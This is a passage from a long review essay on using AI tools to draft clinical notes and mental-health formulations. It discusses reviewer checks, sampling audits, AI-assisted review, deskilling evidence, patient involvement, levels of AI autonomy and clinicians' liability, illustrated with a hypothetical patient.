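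For a formulation, the tool could instead show two or three rival explanations side by side. One might centre on the patient's partner controlling her money, another on her stopping sertraline, and a third on perfectionism. This is meant to keep reviewers from settling on one explanation too early. Given the radiology result, each explanation should come with the evidence for and against it and a question that would help distinguish it from the others.

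Rival formulations are still a reasonable but untested idea. The closest test is the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which a tool compared its own diagnoses with the clinician's, but the trial didn't isolate the effect of that comparison. Rival formulations will fail if they all start from the same incomplete summary, because none of them will include Ms A's partner. They also give the reviewer more to read.

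### A second AI as checker

A second AI can compare a draft with the source record and flag possible errors before the clinician opens it. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested an AI checker on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and a Mayo Clinic chatbot. The checker flagged 322 of the 357 responses that physicians had judged wrong and 50 of the 928 they had accepted.

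If clinicians had reviewed only the responses the checker flagged, they would have read 372 instead of 1,285. About 3.8% of the responses they skipped would have been wrong, compared with 27.8% of all responses. The checker is a useful filter, but replacing review with it would be risky because it used the same model as the chatbot, and the two may share blind spots. Its task was also easier than checking a formulation, because it judged short responses against approved guidance.

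AI checkers are much worse at catching omissions than added or altered facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate consultation notes and made a second version of each with one fact removed, added or altered. They measured how reliably AI checkers rated the flawed version lower, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Eight checker designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

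Rewording the automated checkers' instructions did not solve the problem of missed omissions. The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors, so difficulty with omissions may be specific to machines.

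AI checkers have other limits when used on mental health records or on drafts with citations. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) compared an AI checker with clinicians on timelines drawn from mental health records and found that they agreed less on the rare errors (0.669, where 1 is perfect agreement). *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) found that AI judges rated citations by how plausible they looked unless the judges had outside data on whether the cited papers existed and were relevant.

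A checker may be more useful for directing a clinician's attention. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built software that flags summary sentences in red if the source may not support them, and source sentences in blue if they seem important but are missing from the summary. They set the threshold for blue flags using documents with known omissions, aiming to miss no more than 15% of omissions on average.

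Three clinicians then completed 75 reviews, about half of them with flags. They found 50.4% of the omissions without flags. With flags, the clinicians and the software together identified 79.0%, and reviews still took about 11 minutes. But the share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, not a significant increase. In an automated check, their edits reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without flags. The software drew attention to more omissions, but the study doesn't show that the finished summaries were better.

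Too many flags can also be a problem. The software flagged about 29% of the sentences in recorded consultations but about 66% of those in long hospital records, which is so many that the reviewer might as well read the whole record.

### How long a check should take

Doctors in the Leicestershire study took an average of 52 minutes to write a formulation by hand. We assume that a reviewer would take two minutes to skim the machine's draft, or 15 minutes to check it against the source record.

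| | Two-minute skim | 15-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved compared with writing by hand | 50 minutes | 37 minutes |
| What the reviewer can read | The draft, once | The draft and a short interview |
| Problems it could reveal in Ms A's draft | The unsupported claim about perfectionism, and perhaps the word "non-adherent" | Those two, her reason for stopping sertraline, and the remark about her partner |

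The longer check still saves about three quarters as much time as the skim. The extra 13 minutes give the reviewer a chance to find errors that they couldn't find by reading the draft alone.

The value of those minutes depends on how common serious errors are. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated 356 drafts from a scribe, and 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. Suppose a skim catches 10% of such errors and a full check catches half, roughly the share of omissions that clinicians found without flags in the study by Bedi and colleagues. For every 100 drafts, the full check would then catch about two more serious errors (5.3 × 0.4) and take nearly 22 more hours (100 × 13 minutes), or about 10 hours for each extra error caught.

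If 30% of formulations contained a serious error, reviewers would spend less than two hours for each one they found. Nobody knows the true rate. Ten hours is a long time to spend correcting a minor detail, but not to discover that a patient may be unsafe at home.

Fifteen minutes may not be enough to check a draft against its transcript. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* assumes a reading speed of roughly 240 words a minute. At that speed, a 2,700-word transcript takes about 11 minutes to read, leaving less than four for reading the draft and making any corrections. The transcript of an hour-long assessment could easily run to 9,000 words, which would take more than 37 minutes to read.

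The clinician who conducted the interview can reasonably search its transcript for particular points. A supervisor who wasn't there would have to read it in full, which would use up most of the time saved.

### Auditing a sample

A service can't recheck every draft, but it can have someone carefully check a random sample against the source records. Suppose the auditor checks 300 drafts and finds no serious errors. If the true rate were 1%, each draft would have a 99% chance of being free of serious error, and the chance of 300 such drafts in a row would be

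0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

The service can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of drafts checked. One serious error in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A service that produces 10,000 drafts a year could have serious errors in up to about 100 of them (1%) even if the auditor finds none in the sample. If the auditor catches only half of serious errors, that limit rises to about 200 drafts (2%).

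An overall sample can also hide problems in small groups of consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, found that 38% of the 141 who used ambient tools reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room. If only 20 of the 300 audited drafts came from such consultations, finding no errors in them would show only that their error rate is below about 14%. The service should sample more drafts from these consultations.

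The auditor also needs a fixed definition of a serious error. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues had an AI reviewer assess the same suspected errors under strict and lenient instructions. It confirmed 9.3% under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the lenient ones. A service that changes its definition between audits could mistake the resulting change in its error rate for better or worse performance.

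To know what review adds, a service needs to audit both the drafts before review, to measure the tool alone, and the signed notes, to measure the tool and the reviewers together. It should repeat the audits when the supplier updates the model, and the law may require continued monitoring anyway.

### Edit rates and planted errors

Software can easily record how much of each draft reviewers change. In the scribe pilot run by Taylor and colleagues, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A sudden rise in untouched notes could be an early sign that reviewers have stopped checking.

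However, an edit rate doesn't measure how often drafts contain errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians correct names and doses, but also turn paragraphs into lists, move text under other headings and cut repetition. A reviewer could rewrite half the draft and still miss the omitted remark about Ms A's partner, which takes only five words to restore. A reviewer may also leave a note unedited because it was correct.

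The type of edit is more informative than the amount. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted none. This suggests they were filling gaps, but it doesn't show whether they looked for false statements.

A service can test review more directly by giving reviewers practice drafts with planted errors, along with the source records, and counting how many errors they correct. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an accidental test of this kind. One AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from it removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in.

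For formulations, the planted errors should include missing facts, loaded words and guesses presented as findings, as well as wrong doses. The service should also mix in sound drafts to measure how often reviewers make correct statements wrong, because the accuracy formula uses that rate too. Small tests give only rough estimates. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%.

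These tests should use fictional patients so that no planted error can reach a real record. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so the result is probably an upper limit on what they catch in a busy clinic. The tests can also train reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, which would let clinicians learn what they miss before it affects a patient.

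## Whether the tool supports or replaces clinical judgement

A reviewer can catch every planted error in a draft without thinking much about the patient. Checking statements against a record is different from explaining why someone is unhappy, and clinicians work out much of that explanation while they write.

### What a clinician does while writing

A clinician writing a formulation chooses which facts to include, decides how much each matters, notices what is missing, and turns the gaps into questions for the next meeting. Chen, Leung and Bajra (2026), in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, call this side of a clinical note the "note to self". They worry that clinicians who hand over the writing will do less of the thinking that goes with it. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* likewise describes note-writing as a way to organise one's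 thoughts and find gaps in one's knowledge.

Suppose a better tool drafts a new account of Ms A. The draft includes her low mood, her overdose at 19, her stopping sertraline because of side effects, and her partner's control of her money. Every sentence is true, and the earlier guess about perfectionism has been removed. A reviewer could check the draft against the transcript and sign it.

A clinician writing from scratch would soon get stuck. They could not write that Ms A's mood fell after she stopped sertraline, because nobody asked her when she stopped. They also could not write that her partner's control keeps her mood low without knowing which came first, or what happens if she spends money without asking. They would realise that they don't know what led to the overdose or whom she turns to now. They could then ask about each of these gaps at the next appointment. The AI draft lists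 the facts without connecting them, so a reviewer can approve it without noticing that nobody yet knows how they connect.

A draft can also lead people to abandon their own wording. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026), first-year medical students at Yale wrote up a simulated consultation, and 47 of them then revised their notes after seeing an AI scribe's version. The number whose statement of the patient's main complaint was fully acceptable fell from 21 to 16, a statistically borderline change. Full marks required the duration of the symptoms, which only eight of the 47 AI notes included in that section. Some students had probably copied the shorter wording. Scores for the other sections hardly changed.

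### A test for substitution

To check whether the tool has supported or replaced a reviewer's judgement, a supervisor can close the draft and ask the reviewer to defend the formulation or write a different one. If the reviewer can't, the tool has replaced their judgement, even though their name is on the note.

A psychologist defending the claim that Ms A's partner keeps her mood low should be able to say which of Ms A's remarks support it, what evidence would count against it, and why it is more convincing than the explanation based on sertraline. Someone who has only checked the draft for accuracy might not be able to do this.

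Writing a different formulation is harder than justifying the AI's, because people can usually find reasons for an explanation they have just read. The supervisor might ask what would explain Ms A's low mood if her partner had nothing to do with it. A psychologist who then tries to work out when Ms A stopped taking sertraline is thinking about the case independently.

Passing the test shows that a reviewer can formulate, but not that they did so before signing, or that their formulation is right. A trainee who fails may never have had the skill, so a single failure doesn't show that the tool did any harm. Supervisors would learn more by repeating the test over several months.

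### The argument from deskilling

Clinicians stay skilled at formulation by practising it, and a tool that writes formulations gives them less practice. Reviewers need the same skill to judge the tool's drafts, so their checks may get worse as they come to depend on the tool. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* describes psychiatry as especially exposed to this risk because it relies heavily on formulation.

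Losing a skill is harder to dismiss for formulation than for finding growths in the bowel, even if a better tool is always available. A tool can draft only from what the patient said, which depends partly on what the clinician asked. A clinician who has stopped thinking about what keeps a problem going may never ask Ms A about her life at home, and the tool can't supply the answer she would have given.

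The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

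The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that it is unclear how the researchers selected the patients, and that they did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The researchers adjusted for known differences between the two groups, but others may remain. The fall is more striking because the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and that difference alone should have raised the detection rate slightly.

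In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

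A Norwegian trial tested more directly whether any loss of skill lasts (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI again |
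|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |

The Norwegian researchers counted polyps of at least 5 mm and the Polish ones counted adenomas, so detection rates are not comparable between the countries. Detection did not change significantly between the first and last phases in either Norwegian group. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of a finding in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is consistent with a small lasting loss, but hard to reconcile with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

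The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors performed their unaided procedures in the same months that they used AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary, disappearing once the AI is removed. A temporary decline would also be consistent with a change of habits.

Longer exposure to AI does not necessarily cause a decline either. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) cites a three-year Japanese study in which detection without AI did not worsen. The letter's main complaint is that doctors in that study found more large adenomas and invasive cancers in procedures without AI than with it, possibly because the AI drew their attention to trivial growths.

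*Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as an early signal and describes it as the only direct evidence found in its search, but does not discuss the Norwegian trial. Together, the studies suggest that clinicians' unaided performance may dip during periods when they use AI, but there is little evidence so far that experienced clinicians permanently lose a skill.

Finding a polyp is a quick visual task, so these results may not carry over to formulation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* raises the possibility for mental health only as a hypothetical. If the results do carry over, the Polish pattern would be the more relevant one, because a psychologist who uses AI drafts in most appointments but has to formulate alone in a crisis alternates between aided and unaided work, much as the Polish doctors did.

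### Never learning the skill

*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* distinguishes deskilling in experienced clinicians from "never-skilling", in which trainees fail to acquire a skill because AI does the difficult part for them. A service could detect deskilling by comparing clinicians with their own earlier performance, but a trainee who has always used AI drafts has no earlier unaided performance to use as a baseline. The Norwegian trial could not test for never-skilling because all its participants had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies.

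Most of the evidence comes from outside medicine. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments on what people could do on their own after using AI.

| What people practised | What the AI did | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, about 1,000 students | Acted as an ordinary chatbot | Exam scores 17% lower than without AI |
| School mathematics, same trial | Gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable difference from students without AI |
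| A new programming library | Helped professional engineers learn it | Quiz scores 17% lower |
| Empathic communication, 968 people | Assessed and guided their own attempts | Improvement of 0.98 standard deviations |

AI seems to help learners when they still do the thinking themselves and to harm them when it replaces their thinking. Fan warns that this explanation is not yet established, because the trials randomised the kind of help people received, not how much they thought.

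Good work produced with AI can hide the problem. The mathematics students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without it, but worse in the exam. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which predictions based on people's performance with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. People who asked for AI help also did worse once it was gone, but they had chosen to ask, so they may already have differed from the others. A supervisor who sees only a trainee's AI-assisted formulations could easily overestimate how well the trainee would do without AI.

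The closest evidence on formulation comes from Dai and colleagues, who studied five novice counsellors using GPT-4o. Two adopted its material directly, and one of them ended up with a worse formulation. Two others kept their own view and added a little. The fifth used the AI's version to find and fill gaps in their own, and produced the best work. The study did not test the counsellors later without AI.

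The novices also rated the AI's formulations more highly than supervisors did. Novices gave the formulations 4.2 out of 5 for complexity and supervisors gave them 2.9, though the two groups did not always rate the same texts. The supervisors found the AI's analysis superficial and formulaic. Novices who can't see that a formulation is shallow will not be able to correct it, even if they read it carefully.

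At Yale, nine of the 12 students with the weakest notes improved after seeing the AI's version, while two thirds of those with the strongest notes got worse. Some of this is probably chance, because an unusually low or high mark tends to be followed by one closer to the average. The students had written their own notes first, which may have protected them. Ten of the 47 students thought that AI notes might make it harder for them to learn to write good ones.

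Chen and colleagues would let trainees use scribes only after showing that they can write a good note themselves, and *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests a similar restriction on AI tools in clinical care. *From authoring to editing* argues that reviewing drafts is a separate skill that training programmes should teach. Trainees need both skills, so they could begin by writing formulations unaided, then learn to review drafts, and still write an occasional formulation without AI so that a supervisor can see what they can do.

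### The patient's part

A clinician often builds a formulation with the patient by offering a rough explanation and asking what is wrong with it. A machine summary can get in the way by replacing the patient's words with standard clinical ones. Suppose Ms A had said, "My partner looks after my card." A draft might turn this into "financial stressors", and the next clinician might suggest debt advice. A clinician who read Ms A's own words would be more likely to ask whether she can have the card back.

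The ten patients Lizarazo Jimenez and colleagues interviewed in Devon wanted summaries to include how they prefer to communicate and recent events such as a trauma, a loss or caring for a relative. The eight clinicians also wanted social and emotional context, but in a concise and structured form. A summary in that form is quicker to read but can leave out the patient's own account. Ten people can't represent patients in general, and the interviews were not specifically about mental health care.

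Clinicians' own notes have the same weakness, because they focus mainly on biomedical matters. A tool with a full transcript could preserve more of a patient's voice than a clinician working from memory. A service could have the tool quote the patient's description of the main problem and their own explanation for it.

Models can also write in a way that leaves room for the patient's views. In *AI meets psychology*, Tan, Cervin and colleagues (2025) asked five experienced psychologists to rate answers from seven models available in July 2024. The higher-rated answers presented therapy as a collaboration and made modest claims about what the model could know. But a draft that describes collaboration does not replace asking Ms A what she thinks. She may find it easier to correct a few rough ideas than a polished page.

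Consent to a recording doesn't necessarily cover all of this. Ms A might agree to it so that the clinician can stop typing, without realising that software will also suggest why she is unhappy. The clinician should explain both uses and let her refuse either one. She needs to know who could read the result. If her partner can open her online health record, a sentence about who controls her money could put her in danger, and worry about that danger might stop her from mentioning the money.

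### When the alternative is no formulation

These objections rest on comparing the tool with a clinician who formulates carefully, but many patients don't see such a clinician. *A comparison of the quality of integrated case formulations*, the Leicestershire study, cites earlier research in which formulations were almost absent from psychiatric assessment letters or were of poor quality. More training may not easily fix this. In the Leicestershire study, more senior doctors did not score significantly higher, and doctors who had been taught the format scored 4.5 points lower out of 36 than those who had not. The study included only 20 doctors, so the result on teaching may not hold up, and earlier studies found that teaching helps.

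If Ms A's letter would otherwise contain only a diagnosis and a prescription, even an imperfect draft could improve her care. The next clinician might learn from it that side effects made her stop sertraline, or that her partner controls her money. This is the best argument for drafting tools. It is strongest when clinicians know how to formulate but lack the time, and weaker when they lack the skill, because they may not know what to correct.

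When a formulation is missing, the next reader can see that the work still needs doing, but a fluent paragraph that nobody has thought about can look like finished work. A service could reduce this risk by labelling the text "ideas to explore" until a clinician has discussed it with the patient. It should also sample its existing letters before introducing the tool, so that it can compare the drafts with what its clinicians actually write.

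### Time to listen and help with learning

AI may also give clinicians more time for patients. *From authoring to editing* describes an evaluation covering 8,581 clinicians at five academic health centres. Those who adopted a scribe spent an average of 13 fewer minutes in the electronic record per eight hours. The larger benefit may come during the appointment, because a clinician who isn't typing is more likely to see Ms A hesitate when she mentions money. This is plausible but uncertain, and *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* found no published studies of whether trainee doctors build better relationships with patients when scribes reduce their paperwork.

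A service can still have this benefit if the scribe records the conversation and drafts the factual note, and the clinician writes the formulation. This saves less time, but the clinician still does the part of the writing that raises new questions.

AI can help with teaching too. *Enhancing Psychiatry Training Using an Agentic AI Simulated Consultation Tool* (Rueda, Al-Shamali and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated patient for trainees to interview and a program that assesses their work. Fourteen people tried it, including nine psychiatry residents. They found the patient's symptoms believable but rated the rapport they could build at about 3 out of 5. The program's marks for the residents agreed well with those of two psychiatrists on whole sections but not on individual items. The study tested whether the system worked and did not measure whether using it made anyone a better psychiatrist.

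Other evidence on teaching is mixed. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, a meta-analysis of clinical simulation trials, found no significant difference in skill scores between guidance from large language models and ordinary teaching. Teachers also need to check the material. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study in which GPT-4 described how 184 diseases typically present, and experts judged only 56% of the descriptions good enough for teaching.

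For formulation, the most promising approach is to let the trainee write and have the tool comment. Its comments could include questions about what evidence links Ms A's partner to her low mood, or what would distinguish that explanation from the one about sertraline. Questions alone may not be enough. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which those given only prompts to reflect often did not act on them, while a mixture of prompts and direct advice led to the most revision. The tool should therefore also point out specific gaps, such as the missing date when Ms A stopped taking sertraline.

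## Who reviews and who answers for errors

Even if a trainee writes Ms A's formulation and the tool only comments on it, somebody has to approve the final text. Only some reviewers could tell that her partner is missing from it, however carefully the others read. Whoever signs it may later have to answer for it to an employer, a licensing board or a court.

### Choosing a reviewer

To stop an error, a reviewer needs information that reveals it, time to use that information, and the authority to reject the draft, but few reviewers have all three.

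The clinician who interviewed Ms A is best placed to notice the omission, because they may remember the remark without opening the transcript. But a clinician who opens six patients' drafts at the end of the day may no longer be sure who said what, so a service should leave a few minutes for review after each appointment. The interviewing clinician can also rewrite the draft without asking anyone. However, they won't notice what they failed to ask, and if they already favour perfectionism as an explanation, a draft that gives the same explanation will seem complete to them.

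A colleague who was not at the interview comes to the explanation fresh, and may ask what evidence there is for perfectionism or object to "non-adherent". But they can't tell that a remark is missing unless they read the transcript. If they are checking the note as a favour between appointments, they will rarely have time to do that, or feel entitled to rewrite another person's note.

A supervisor has more authority than a colleague but often no more information. At about 37 minutes per transcript, a supervisor responsible for 20 one-hour assessments a week would need more than 12 hours just to read the transcripts. A short conversation would be a better use of the time. The supervisor could ask the clinician to put the draft aside and describe Ms A's life at home. A clinician who remembers the remark about money may mention it within a minute or two.

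A trainee's value as a reviewer depends on whether they conducted the interview. If they did, they may know more about Ms A than the supervisor, though they may not recognise control of money as a possible sign of abuse. A trainee who wasn't at the interview, and was given the checking only because their time is cheaper, has neither a memory of what Ms A said nor the supervisor's experience. Trainees may also hesitate to overrule a tool that their supervisor uses, so a service should tell them that they can reject a draft without permission.

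Ms A knows that her partner controls her money, and she can correct details that nobody else could check. To do so, she has to know that software wrote the draft. At a November 2024 meeting of advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the patient advocate Grace Cordovano said, "We have no idea where [AI is] being applied in our care." MedTech Dive reports that she also cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to be told when AI is used in decisions or messages about their care.

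Patients miss errors too. The FDA has pointed out that patients' limited expertise can make an AI's mistakes harder for them to recognise, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Ms A may not know whether her symptoms meet the criteria for a diagnosis. She can ask for a correction but usually can't insist on one. For her safety, she should see the draft in private at the clinic.

If a hospital audit team's sample included Ms A's note, the team would probably read it months after her assessment, too late to help her. But the team may notice that the tool repeatedly leaves remarks about partners or money out of its drafts, a pattern no single reviewer would see, and the team may be able to have the tool withdrawn.

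The legal scholar Nicholson Price would rely more on checks of this kind. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) explains that Price wants regulators to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, so that it can eventually work without constant supervision in places with little medical expertise. Experts would then spot-check products already on the market. The proposal accounts for clinicians' limited time. To check summaries, though, the experts would need the interviews as well as the notes.

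| Reviewer | Could they notice that the partner is missing? | Time and authority to reject the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician who heard Ms A | Yes, if they review soon after the interview | Full authority, little time |
| Colleague who did not | Only from the transcript | Little of either |
| Trainee | Yes if they did the interview, otherwise only from the transcript | Often some time, weak authority |
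| Supervisor | Only from the transcript or by questioning the clinician | Full authority, little time |
| Ms A | Yes, if she sees the draft and feels safe to speak | Can ask for a correction |
| Audit team | Only with the transcript, and too late for her | Time for a sample, and perhaps authority over the tool |

Adding reviewers helps only if each one brings something new. Suppose the interviewing clinician notices half of all omissions, and the patient notices half of those that remain. Together they find

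1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.5) = 0.75, or 75%.

A supervisor who reads only the draft has almost no chance of noticing an omission, so adding their review as a third check leaves the figure at about 75%. The extra check could lower the figure if the clinician reviews less carefully because someone senior will sign afterwards.

The clinician who heard Ms A should review the draft first, and Ms A should check the facts. The supervisor's time is better spent on the explanation, where a fresh view is useful even from someone who wasn't in the room.

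### How much authority the tool has

The right check also depends on what the software can do with its output. A poor summary has no effect until someone reads it, whereas a prescription can reach the pharmacy within minutes. Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale of autonomy in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The examples in the table apply this scale to Ms A.

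| Level | Name | Human authorisation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | None for an action, because the tool takes none | A summary of her interview |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The clinician decides what to do with the advice | A formulation that points towards a treatment |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Explicit, informed approval of this particular action before it goes ahead | A prepared prescription awaiting approval |
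| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Permission and limits set in advance, with no approval of each case | Renewal of a prescription within fixed limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | No approval of each case | Adjusting her treatment over several months |

The boundaries that matter most are between A1 and A2, where the software begins to prepare actions that it or another system can carry out, and between A2 and A3, where it no longer needs a person to approve each action at the time. For example, software that fills in a prescription is at A2 if it waits for a doctor's approval and at A3 if it can send the prescription by itself.

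Liu and Liu classify a task and its action within a particular workflow, so a single product can be at several levels. A scribe that shows a summary to the clinician is at A0. If it can also file the summary in the record, the filing is arguably a separate action, at A2 when the clinician must approve it and at A3 when the software files it automatically after a day. A hospital could move the filing from A2 to A3 by changing one setting.

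The word "informed" in the definition of A2 sets a high standard. A doctor asked to approve a new sertraline prescription for Ms A would need to know that she stopped taking it because of side effects. A doctor who sees only "non-adherent" and presses the approval button has not made an informed decision.

For the higher levels, Liu and Liu suggest a written "automation scope of practice" that defines what a system may do and under what conditions, much as a hospital defines what a nurse or a junior doctor may do alone. An "autonomy safety case" would give the evidence for granting that authority and the remaining risks. If the conditions no longer hold, the system would lose some or all of its authority. Liu and Liu add that more autonomy is optional, and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

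The scale has not yet been independently tested, and hospitals might classify the same tool differently. It also suits prescriptions better than formulations. A formulation stays at A1 because a psychologist decides what to do with it, yet it could misdirect months of therapy. Services should not treat a low level on this scale as a reason to check less carefully.

### What professional bodies ask of clinicians

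Professional bodies generally hold clinicians responsible for how they use AI output. In its 2025 ethical guidance, the American Psychological Association tells psychologists in health care to evaluate AI-generated content critically and not to follow its recommendations blindly, because they remain responsible for the final decision. The American Psychiatric Association advised its members in 2023 to take an active part in overseeing AI-driven decision support and to treat it as an aid to their judgement.

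In general medicine, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, issued guidance in 2024 that makes doctors answerable for their use of AI. According to Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association (AMA), worried that doctors would be held liable under both the guidance and a new federal rule against discrimination in health care. If an algorithm led to discrimination against a patient, Ehrenfeld said, "you, solely the clinician, are liable now". The remark concerned discrimination, but the complaint also applies to malpractice, because doctors did not build the algorithm and often can't inspect it.

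In October 2026 the AMA published a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Its central principle is that AI must be backed by evidence before it is given clinical authority (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*, Becker's Hospital Review). The AMA has also called for FDA oversight in proportion to risk.

The two approaches fit together reasonably well. Before a psychologist can oversee a tool properly, someone has to show how often it omits facts or presents guesses as findings, and a single practitioner can't collect that evidence. A general duty of oversight also leaves employers to decide whether a supervisor who is told to evaluate Ms A's draft critically should read the transcript, and who will see the supervisor's other patients in the meantime.

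### How a signature moves blame

In *AI in clinical documentation*, Castro (2026) describes a hospital doctor looking through a patient's chart before the morning round. An AI assistant has drafted the progress note, an algorithm has flagged the patient as likely to get worse, and another tool has suggested more tests. The doctor agrees with most of it and clicks "sign". Castro asks who is responsible for the reasoning if the patient deteriorates that night.

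In most malpractice claims, the patient has to show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable clinician, and caused harm by doing so. A signature is useful evidence on the second point because it shows that the clinician adopted the note, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they could have found the error.

A patient may also be able to sue the hospital, either as the clinician's employer or for its own failings. The patient may also be able to sue the company that made the tool, for a defective design or inadequate warnings. Claims against software companies can be difficult because a court may doubt that software counts as a product, and the company can argue that it told clinicians to check every draft. Under its contract with the company, the hospital may also have to pay for errors.

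Suppose Ms A later comes to serious harm at home, and a review finds that nobody asked about her safety. The clinician who interviewed her heard the remark about money, so they can reasonably be asked why they didn't follow it up, whatever the draft contained. The supervisor who countersigned the note never heard the remark, and had three minutes to check a fluent page that showed no sign of a gap. Yet the supervisor may be the most senior person named on the note, and therefore the easiest to blame.

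The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails. The supervisor's signature protects the company that built the scribe and the managers who allowed three minutes for the check, but it did not protect Ms A.

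A fairer test would be whether a reasonable reviewer with the same information and time would have found the error. A doctor who signed for escitalopram three times a day would fail, because the dose is visibly wrong. The supervisor would probably pass the test on the missing partner but might fail it on perfectionism, since a careful reader could have asked for evidence.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, apply a similar principle to machines that physically move or treat patients. They argue that people should have control at the points where they can change the outcome, and that records should be good enough to hold people accountable fairly. For a written draft, a fair investigation would need the original text, the reviewer's edits, and a log of whether the reviewer could open the transcript and did so. These records would help show whether a supervisor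 had reviewed the draft carefully. Keeping them also means storing more of what Ms A said, so the service would have to limit who can see them and for how long.

Clinicians who sign a note could state more precisely what they checked, such as "I interviewed this patient and checked this note against my recollection" or "I discussed this formulation with the clinician but did not read the transcript." The second statement would not excuse a supervisor who should have read the transcript. But the next clinician would know what nobody has checked, and managers could see how often senior clinicians sign on the basis of the draft alone.

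### Blame for following and for ignoring the tool

Clinicians may be blamed both for following bad AI advice and for rejecting good advice. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) calls this a "no-win" position, in which physicians answer for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand. The article reports a warning that AI could add to physicians' legal risk and burnout if health systems don't support them.

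The legal standard for negligence is what a reasonable clinician would have done at the time, so a doctor can be wrong without being negligent. Jurors may find this standard hard to apply because they hear about the decision after the harm, when the right answer seems obvious.

Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how real jurors might decide. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or unusual treatment and a physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every story. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not protect the physician in the same way.

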